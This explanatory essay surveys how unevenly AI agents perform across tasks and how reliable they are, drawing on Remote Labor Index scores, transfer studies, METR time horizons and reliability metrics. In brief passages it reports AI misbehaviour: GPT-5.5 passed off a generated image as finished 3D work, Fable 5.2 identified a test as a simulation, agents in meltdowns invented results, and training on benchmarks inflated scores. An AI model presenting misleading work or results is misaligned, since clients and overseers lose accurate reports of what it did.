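As with MIRI's list of vocational exams, probably no single person could meet the index's human standard in every field, so the index compares one AI system with a whole market of specialists. This is fair for a client who can hire any of them, but it is a far stricter test of breadth than most people could pass.

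### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports a much larger jump in the ranking of 10 November 2026. The last column of the table converts each percentage into a number of projects.

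| Model | Ranking | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
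| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some articles give 16.1% for Fable 5, which corresponds to 35 of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the team could evaluate only those 218 before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 of 240, which suggests that the Center later graded those 22 projects and passed three of them.

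Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by one project, and sampling error alone could put Fable 5.2's result anywhere from about 35% to 48%. Fable 5.2's lead over every other model is still far too large to be due to chance.

Changes in the test conditions also contributed to the rise since launch, along with better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By mid-2026 the Center allowed $50, and $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. Each model worked for up to 24 hours on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications. A separate critic agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center found that this review and revision improved results, so rerunning the 2025 models under the new conditions would probably narrow the difference.

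### Where the projects fail

A low automation rate does not by itself show that capability is uneven. A system slightly worse than the professional at everything would score close to zero, and a small improvement at everything could then raise its score close to 100%. To distinguish such a system from one with uneven capability, researchers need to know which projects succeed and how badly the others fail.

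Most of the failures at launch fell well short of success. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, often work that looked childish or amateurish. In 35.7% the work was incomplete, with missing files or videos that broke off early, and 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. Another 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. These categories overlap. Successes clustered in a few fields, mainly sound effects, logos and advertisements, report writing, data retrieval, and separating voices from music.

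On the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 produced both strong and weak work. It delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture would have thought GPT-5.5 could do the whole job.

Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, far more than the handful that agents could do at launch, but a single percentage per model does not show whether it succeeds in the same few fields or in many more. The gain could come from mastering logos and reports or from starting to succeed at architecture and animation, and only the latter would be strong evidence of greater breadth.

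### Longer projects are not harder

The Center also checked whether success falls as projects take people longer. For all three models it tested in mid-2026, success stayed flat or rose slightly. The time horizon, which sums up a model by the length of task it can complete, therefore fits these results poorly, although it works in narrower fields such as coding. The models still could not do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, yet they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

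This resembles the nearly flat curve that the MIT study presented as evidence for a rising tide, but the Center takes its own flat curve as a sign of a jagged frontier. Either curve alone fits both interpretations. But the Center's examples suggest that success on freelance work depends largely on features of the task other than length, such as whether it involves listening to music.

The curves are based on little data, however. GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects, so if the Center had split the projects into five groups by length, each group would have averaged three successes. A moderate decline could easily go undetected with so few. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would allow a much better test.

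### Errors that users cannot see coming

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that an AI system's unevenness harms users more than you'd expect from its average quality, because they can't see in advance where it is weak.

Gans compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it knows the answer to, and the planks between them are its guesses. Long planks sag more than short ones. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone who walks across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who considers spans above 6 metres unsafe should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average is below that limit.

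In the formal version, tasks lie along a line and the known answers are scattered at random, with an average of *λ* per unit of length. For a task between two known answers, the system's best guess is a weighted average of the two. The expected squared error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, and it averages *X*/6 over a gap of length *X*. The average gap is 1/*λ*, but a randomly chosen task lies in a gap with an average length of 2/*λ*, because long gaps contain more tasks. Users therefore see an average squared error of 1/(3*λ*), twice the 1/(6*λ*) for a gap of average length.

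Gans then sets the value of an answer at 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the error at which using the system is no better than doing without it. *q* is small when mistakes are serious or hard to check. A user who cannot tell good answers from bad should adopt the system only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*). A user who knows the likely error of each answer can accept the reliable ones and ignore the rest, and always gets some benefit. When *q* is exactly 1/(3*λ*), the first user gains nothing overall, but by Gans's formula the second still gets about a third of the value of an error-free system.

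Building a larger model is like adding pylons. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Average quality improves, but the relative unevenness stays the same. According to Gans, this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. Users can learn from experience where the system is reliable, but this takes a long time when tasks differ in many ways.

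The doubling of users' errors arises when a benchmark gives every gap equal weight, as the engineer did. A test that samples tasks as users meet them avoids this bias, and the Remote Labor Index comes closer to such a test because it uses real commissions. The claim that unevenness persists also depends on new knowledge being added at random. If developers fill the longest gaps first, the bridge becomes more regular. With the original number of pylons evenly spaced, every span would be 5 metres and the walker's average would fall from 6.8 metres to 5. Gans treats targeting gaps as a separate investment from making models larger. He also notes that some regions could stay sparse even in a very large model if coverage varies systematically between them.

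### Whether the valleys are filling

Some weak spots are disappearing quickly, so one could object that they won't matter for long. Gemini's visual reasoning went from below the human average to above it in one generation, and the best automation rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. The Center for AI Safety has claimed that this rate doubles every three months, and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The past figures fit that pace, with about four doublings in twelve and a half months. But the rate can double only once more because, as Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage cannot exceed 100.

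This reply is strong against the claim that current weaknesses are permanent. It is weaker against the claim that a gap between best and worst tasks persists, because the level of performance and the size of the gap can change separately. For example, a hypothetical model succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another. If its successor's odds of success are 81 times higher on both, performance improves but the ratio between the two tasks' odds stays the same.

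| | Stronger task | Weaker task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| New model | 99.9% | 90% | 10 points |

The gap has almost closed in percentage points but has not changed in odds, and the new model fails about 73 times as often on the weaker task as on the stronger one. Whether capability is still uneven therefore depends on the quality a user requires. A user who can tolerate one failure in ten may now treat the two tasks alike, while a hospital or a bank may not. Similarly, after the doubling in Gans's bridge example, a walker with a limit of 6 metres can cross safely, but a walker with a limit of 3 metres still faces long spans most of the way.

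The latest models have also improved unevenly. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi reviews the model's published results and finds large gains on some tests and none on others. The table compares Fable 5.2 with the best earlier Claude model on each test.

| Test | Best earlier Claude model | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 58.7% | 74.6% |
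| OfficeQA (office documents) | 80% | 83% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 62% | 60% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 91.2% | 85.6% |

Some of these differences are probably noise, and a model near full marks has little room to improve. Neither explanation fits the legal test, where Fable 5.2's very low score barely changed while its rate on freelance projects nearly doubled. Fable 5.2 also did poorly in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, where it paid 40% more for its stock and had difficulty retaining information. That result is harder to interpret, because the model identified the business as a simulation and flagged suppliers and customers as possible traps.

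Part of the apparent gap may come from the tests. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often calibrate tests against earlier AI systems rather than people, and choose tasks that are easy to grade. They also note that developers sometimes train models for the tests. If such training has inflated the best scores, the systems' abilities are more even than they appear, but only because their strongest abilities are weaker than the scores suggest.

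Whether the unevenness will last is much less certain than whether it exists. Morris and colleagues expect it to last, and suggest that training on problems with checkable answers may increase it. They also cite research in which abilities appeared abruptly as models grew, although other researchers attribute those jumps to how the tests were scored. Morris and colleagues concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacks, which would make today's unevenness temporary.

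In the meantime, the remaining weaknesses may become harder to spot. In One Useful Thing, Mollick writes that the jaggedness of Fable 5.2 no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe. A user who spots a wrong sum or a false citation knows to check the rest. If failures become rarer but less obvious, users will find it harder to learn which tasks to keep for themselves, and the losses that Gans describes could fall more slowly than the error rate.

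## Whether progress on some tasks carries over to others

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons that scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, the reason is transfer: getting better at one task makes a model better at others. In a "contingent" world, developers improve each task separately, in parallel. The difference matters most for tasks a model does poorly, because transfer would gradually raise those scores even if nobody worked on them.

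### Why the same scores allow different forecasts

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on ten tasks, with one unit of training for each. Each unit adds *a* points to the score on its own task and *b* points to the score on every other task. The score on each of the ten tasks then rises by *a* + 9*b* points, and the score on an eleventh, untrained task rises by 10*b*.

| | *a* | *b* | Gain on each trained task | Gain on the untrained task |
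|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Partial transfer | 11 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Parallel training only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A benchmark table that covers only the ten trained tasks would look identical in all three cases. If some developers train more than others on all ten tasks, their models will rank in the same order on every test, and factor analysis will find a strong general factor whatever the value of *b*. The cases differ on the eleventh task, and on any of the ten that the developer stops training on. Such a task would gain 18 points with full transfer, 9 with partial transfer and none without transfer. Extrapolating from benchmarks to work that developers have not trained for therefore assumes a lot of transfer.

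### What remains without the general factor

Epoch AI looked for signs of the difference in "Claudiness", the second component in its benchmark data. Models good at computer use are at one end of this component, and models good at vision and mathematics are at the other. The five models furthest from the Claude end all come from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component seems to reflect a developer's priorities more than a model's overall strength.

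If progress transferred fully between tasks, Anthropic's work on coding agents should have improved its models at advanced mathematics as much as at coding. It did not, which the analysis treats as a possible but weak sign that transfer is limited. The component is only borderline significant, and it rests partly on estimates because Epoch filled gaps in the data using the scores of similar models. The pattern is also consistent with partial transfer, where extra training on one task helps other tasks but helps that task most.

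Epoch suggests developers' spending on specialised training may be stronger evidence. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Mathematics and coding came first, and demand was growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to create, but training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

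Developers' spending on training models for spreadsheet tasks is evidence against full transfer between tasks. They probably wouldn't pay for this training if mathematics problems taught the same skills for less money. But they might still pay for it if transfer were substantial and customers wanted better spreadsheets soon, so we can infer little from the spending about how much partial transfer there is.

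### Pretraining on broad text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is the most likely to spread ability across tasks, because the text covers almost every subject people write about. Epoch contrasts AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, with early language models, which outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks after training on largely unsorted web text.

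The subjects covered in pretraining also affect what later training can do. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that performance in mathematics, code and science, which are well represented in pretraining, improved substantially after reinforcement learning on other subjects. It attributes this to later training mainly drawing out abilities the model already has. The gains were mostly on easier tests, with little or no improvement on harder ones.

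A model can also learn only the part of a skill that its training rewards. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on a game in which each board has five slots of numbers. Predicting the next board requires the total in the first slot and some memory of earlier boards, but not the other totals. After training, a simple classifier could read the first slot's total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time. Addition works the same way in every slot, yet the network kept a usable result only where the task needed it. It is an open question whether large language models do the same.

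### Training on mathematics alone

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts. It works best where a program can check the answer, so its gains could be concentrated in mathematics and code. Researchers can test this by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance on others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained the other to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They then tested both copies on four sets of mathematics problems, four tests of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and four tests that need little reasoning,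 such as following instructions.

| Average score | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Huan and colleagues report a score of 60.0% on other reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but the four scores they list average 51.0%. About two thirds of the gain comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Imitation raised it further, to 68.6%. Before training, the model may have failed partly because it did not answer in the required form, which almost any training could fix. On the other three tests, the average gain was 9.5 points for reinforcement learning and about 1 point for imitation. Transfer to coding is clearer. The coding score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% after reinforcement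 learning and fell to 21.9% after imitation.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, code, or subjects that depend on knowledge. None improved significantly outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere.

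The results grouped under "elsewhere" vary widely. Training on mathematics helped with code but hurt on knowledge tests in fields such as law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge-based subjects improved in mathematics but got worse in its own domain. Hu and colleagues think that code and mathematics share a way of reasoning, whereas legal and medical questions have much less in common, even with one another. When they repeated the mathematics training on a different model with 3 billion parameters, its scores outside mathematics rose by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points.

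The two studies started from different models. Huan's team used one that had learned little beyond predicting text, so it had more to gain from any practice at answering questions. Hu's small model had already learned from a stronger model how to reason at length. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the starting point matters in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's study. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

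### Why the same training can help or hurt

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that succeed on the training problems more common and others less common. Suppose a model uses strategy A in 20% of its attempts at a new task, B in 30% and C in 50%, and always carries them out correctly. Training on other problems then eliminates C and leaves the balance between A and B unchanged. If only A works on the new task, the success rate rises from 20% to 20/(20 + 30) = 40%. If only C works, the success rate falls from 50% to zero.

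The team checked whether training narrows the choice of strategies by comparing Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers. These strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new, since 16 answers have a 72% chance of missing a strategy that the model uses one time in fifty.

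On this account, gains carry over between tasks that need the same strategies, and tasks that look alike may need different ones. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on logic puzzles often improved performance in mathematics but had inconsistent effects on coding. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), one model trained on small-grid puzzles scored 44.2 points lower on large grids, although the puzzle types were the same. Training on large grids and testing on small ones produced a drop of only 13.6 points.

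### Tools and working habits

Learning to use tools could help ability carry over to more tasks, because the same tool often serves many subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trains models to run code using only mathematics problems, with a standard tool interface to help the skill carry over to other subjects. Ability could also carry over between long tasks, because they share demands such as keeping track of the goal and checking the result.

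Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, tested whether such habits transfer by training a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The tasks covered documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. After training, it ran formal tests of its code in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines as before.

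The average includes losses as well as gains. The trained model solved 77 software tasks that the original had failed, but the net gain was only about 42 of the 731 tasks, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split of 77 to about 35 is too uneven to be chance, though another training run might turn out differently. The model's training also began with imitating 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by Kimi K2.6, another company's model, and some of its better habits may have come from those attempts. Ritchie and colleagues did not compare office training with the same amount of software training, so the study cannot show how much weaker transfer is than direct practice.

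They also report a gain of 9.6 points on Toolathlon, a test of tasks that involve many tools. The software result is better evidence of transfer, because the companion paper *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports some surface overlap between the training tasks and Toolathlon.

Transfer within a field is easier to demonstrate. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on all six outside coding tests they tried. It gained 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The model also improved on three sets of tasks published after the team had collected its training data, so the training cannot have targeted them. Both studies come from Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest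 in showing that the data helps with tasks it doesn't contain.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports transfer in a different skill, predicting how a digital environment will respond to an action. After training only on terminal commands, the model scored 14.2 points higher on terminals, 11.8 on web search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on calls to outside tools. The gains on the other three appeared within the first ten training steps. The paper attributes the transfer to general knowledge of how environments work, but gains this early may partly reflect the model learning what a good prediction looks like.

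### Learning on the job

A system that learns from practice could take on new work it was not trained for. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains models on sequences of tasks so that they learn to use experience from one task in the next. Its preliminary results include some improvement on kinds of tasks that were not in the training.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game to test whether progress on other tasks carries over. A model plays ten games, keeping notes, and its score is the number of objectives it reaches, out of 21, in the better of the last two. Epoch measures learning by subtracting the model's score from a run of only two games. At the end of July 2026, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models reached two to three more.

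If this improvement continues, breadth will depend less on what developers choose to train. This is still a modest form of learning on the job, because the model's notes are its main lasting record of earlier games. An outside audit found that models often left contradictions in their notes or filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Good notes may also be easier to write for a board game than for a job, because nobody counts objectives on a job.

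### Many specialised services

Breadth can come from many systems together rather than from a single one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). A service is an AI system that performs a particular task, such as translation or medical diagnosis (examples from Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*). A large enough collection of services could do almost everything. According to Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI.

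Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI services could do it and help build further services. According to a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, agents are one class of product, and progress does not depend on them. If this theory is right, the range of tasks AI can do will grow as developers add services, even if each service is useful only for its own task. Progress on a new kind of work would then depend mainly on how quickly and cheaply someone can build a service for it.

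The market has developed somewhat differently. Epoch notes that most leading models at least try to do everything, although there are prominent specialised ones, such as Cursor's Tab and OpenAI's Codex series. Broad pretraining probably explains much of this, because it gives developers a single starting point for thousands of tasks, which they would waste by building each service from scratch. But developers extend these models in a way that is closer to Drexler's picture. When they buy training for spreadsheets and then for customer records, they are in effect adding services within one model.

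Drexler's view also implies that AI could become broad even if transfer is weak. At the prices Barber and Denain report, a set of tasks as large as the one Mehta and colleagues used would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million, before the cost of computing. A field as large as software or finance could easily afford that, but an occupation with few employers might not be able to. Without transfer, AI would therefore reach large, profitable fields first, and small ones only after AI itself had made the training cheaper.

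### Work that nobody trained for

Models' performance on new kinds of work that they were not trained for would distinguish between these explanations. With strong transfer, scores on such work should rise with general capability before anyone trains for it. With parallel training alone, they should stay low until developers add suitable training. On Drexler's view, AI would do the work once someone built a service for it, and other systems' scores would not need to change.

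The board game Earthborne Rangers comes fairly close to such a test, and Epoch compares each model's score with the score predicted from its general capability. When the game was launched as a benchmark in July 2026, models played far below expert level. By the time GPT-6 Astra was released in September, the best models averaged above the median of the people Epoch had recruited to play. This is some evidence of transfer, since developers had little commercial reason to train on such an obscure game. But outsiders do not know which other games or planning problems the models were trained on, so Epoch cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. A rise in scores on unfamiliar tasks would be much stronger evidence if the developer also disclosed what it had trained the model to do.

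## How often systems fail, and what reliable use requires

A system that can do an unfamiliar task may still fail at it too often to work without supervision. The acceptable failure rate depends on how errors build up over a long job and how much damage they do.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 70-step job succeeds about half the time.

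| Success per step | 10 steps | 70 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 3% | Below 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 49% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% |

To finish the 70-step job 99 times out of 100, the system can make only one error in about 7,000 steps. Small improvements in per-step reliability are valuable because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job the system can finish at a given success rate.

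*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares nine models and finds that success rates fell as the number of steps grew on every task that was not trivial for the model. It warns that a system that seems reliable at 8 steps may have a success rate near zero by 32. A constant error rate per step would not usually cause such a steep fall, since a system that finishes 90% of 8-step tasks would still finish 66% of 32-step ones. A steeper fall means that later steps are harder or that the system makes more errors as it goes on.

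### Why the formula can be wrong in both directions

The formula underestimates success when a system can repair its mistakes. If the system notices and fixes nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate becomes 0.1% and the 70-step job succeeds 93% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizon, attributes the growth in the length of tasks AI can do mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

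The success rate is also higher than the formula gives when errors cluster on particular jobs. If the system makes no errors on half of its 70-step jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it finishes 62% of the jobs. Repeated attempts at τ-bench, a customer-service test, show such clustering. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 61% of the test's retail tasks on a single attempt. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved a task eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It did so 25% of the time, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

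The formula overestimates the success rate when errors become more frequent during a run. A wrong assumption early on can lead to bad decisions later, and a long record of earlier work can make the model drift from its goal. If the error rate is 1% for the first 35 steps and 3% for the next 35, the success rate drops to 24%.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for this pattern in ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran each model three times on each task in each of two software set-ups. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of the shortest tasks. If tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have four times as many steps, the formula predicts that it would solve 33% of them, but it solved 22%. The team concludes that agents tend to persist in a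 mistake after making it.

The other results support this conclusion less well. Under the same assumption, eight of the ten models did at least slightly better than the formula predicts on tasks of that length. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 85% of them, compared with a predicted 74%. Whether errors become more or less frequent over a run seems to depend on the model.

Reliability also depends on the type of work. Document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes often needed only 4 to 8 actions from the agent, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. With partial credit for completed parts, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, but on document tasks it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

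### Runs that spiral out of control

Some failing agents stop making progress and begin to repeat actions, contradict what they found earlier or invent results. Khanal and colleagues call this a meltdown. They count one when the mix of tools an agent uses over five consecutive steps suddenly becomes much more disordered.

The strongest of ten open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. The researchers attribute this to the stronger models attempting ambitious plans with many steps, whereas weaker ones fail before they get that far. Because the models tested were open-weight, the rate may not apply to the leading commercial systems. The stronger models were still at least as reliable overall as the weaker ones. The best three solved 80% to 83% of the tasks that take a person over two hours, while the weakest two solved 8%.

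A meltdown can still be worse than giving up. An agent that stops after two steps leaves the work undone, but one that acts incoherently for dozens of steps may also overwrite files or send messages that somebody then has to trace. One possible remedy, letting the agent keep notes on what it has learned, did not help on long tasks. It lowered some models' partial-credit scores and made no difference to the rest.

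### METR's time horizon

METR summarises the combined effect of all these errors in one number, called a time horizon. It hires skilled professionals to attempt each task in its collection, which is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the same kind of curve as Mertens and colleagues to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

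METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon on METR's chart at 4 hours. Allowing only one failure in five, instead of one in two, therefore cuts the usable task length to a quarter or less. Errors compounding at a constant rate would produce a similar gap, since the 80% horizon would then be log(0.8)/log(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon.

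The gap between the task lengths at which a system succeeds 50% and 80% of the time depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, success falls so slowly that the fitted curve puts 50% success at tasks that take a person about 100 hours, and 80% success at tasks that take less than three seconds. Hardly any real task is that short. Giving an AI agent smaller pieces of work can make it more reliable, but this would barely help on written office tasks.

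A 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so a system may succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How precise the horizons are

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Mythos Preview. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the set has few very long tasks, and that METR often had to estimate how long these take a person. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities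 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a note from March, METR (2026) reports that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones. The real gap between the two may therefore be smaller than the published one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

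The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

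Time horizons measured on software tasks also do not carry over to all other work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks the answer. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

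### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

A time horizon is still based on average success rates. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | Number of metrics | What they measure |
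|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | 3 | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
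| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team tested the models on GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and on the airline part of τ-bench. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, and again with five rewordings of the instructions. In further runs, the team made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data.

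Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over these two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The newer models were better at estimating their average chance of success, and they broke fewer rules. Their consistency across repeated runs improved less, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more.

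The improvement in reliability looks smaller on some scales than on others. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least reliable agent has an accuracy of 17% and an overall reliability of 0.69 out of 1, while the most reliable has an accuracy of 75% and a reliability of 0.87. Between these two agents, the failure rate falls by 70% and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 58%, so reliability lags accuracy by less than the raw scores suggest. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. But about three quarters of the difference in reliability between the top and bottom agents comes from predictability, and very little comes from robustness, on which almost every agent already scores well.

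The metric for consistent results shows why the dimensions need separate attention. For each task, it is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent with 17% accuracy scores 0.80 because it fails at most tasks every time. An agent with 79% accuracy scores 0.87, which is what it would get if four fifths of the tasks had the same result in all five runs and each of the others had one run that differed from the other four.

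This formula corrects a mistake in an earlier version of the study, which gave a score of zero to any task whose five results were not identical. The team also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file or on websites that host copies of the test. The earlier results are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

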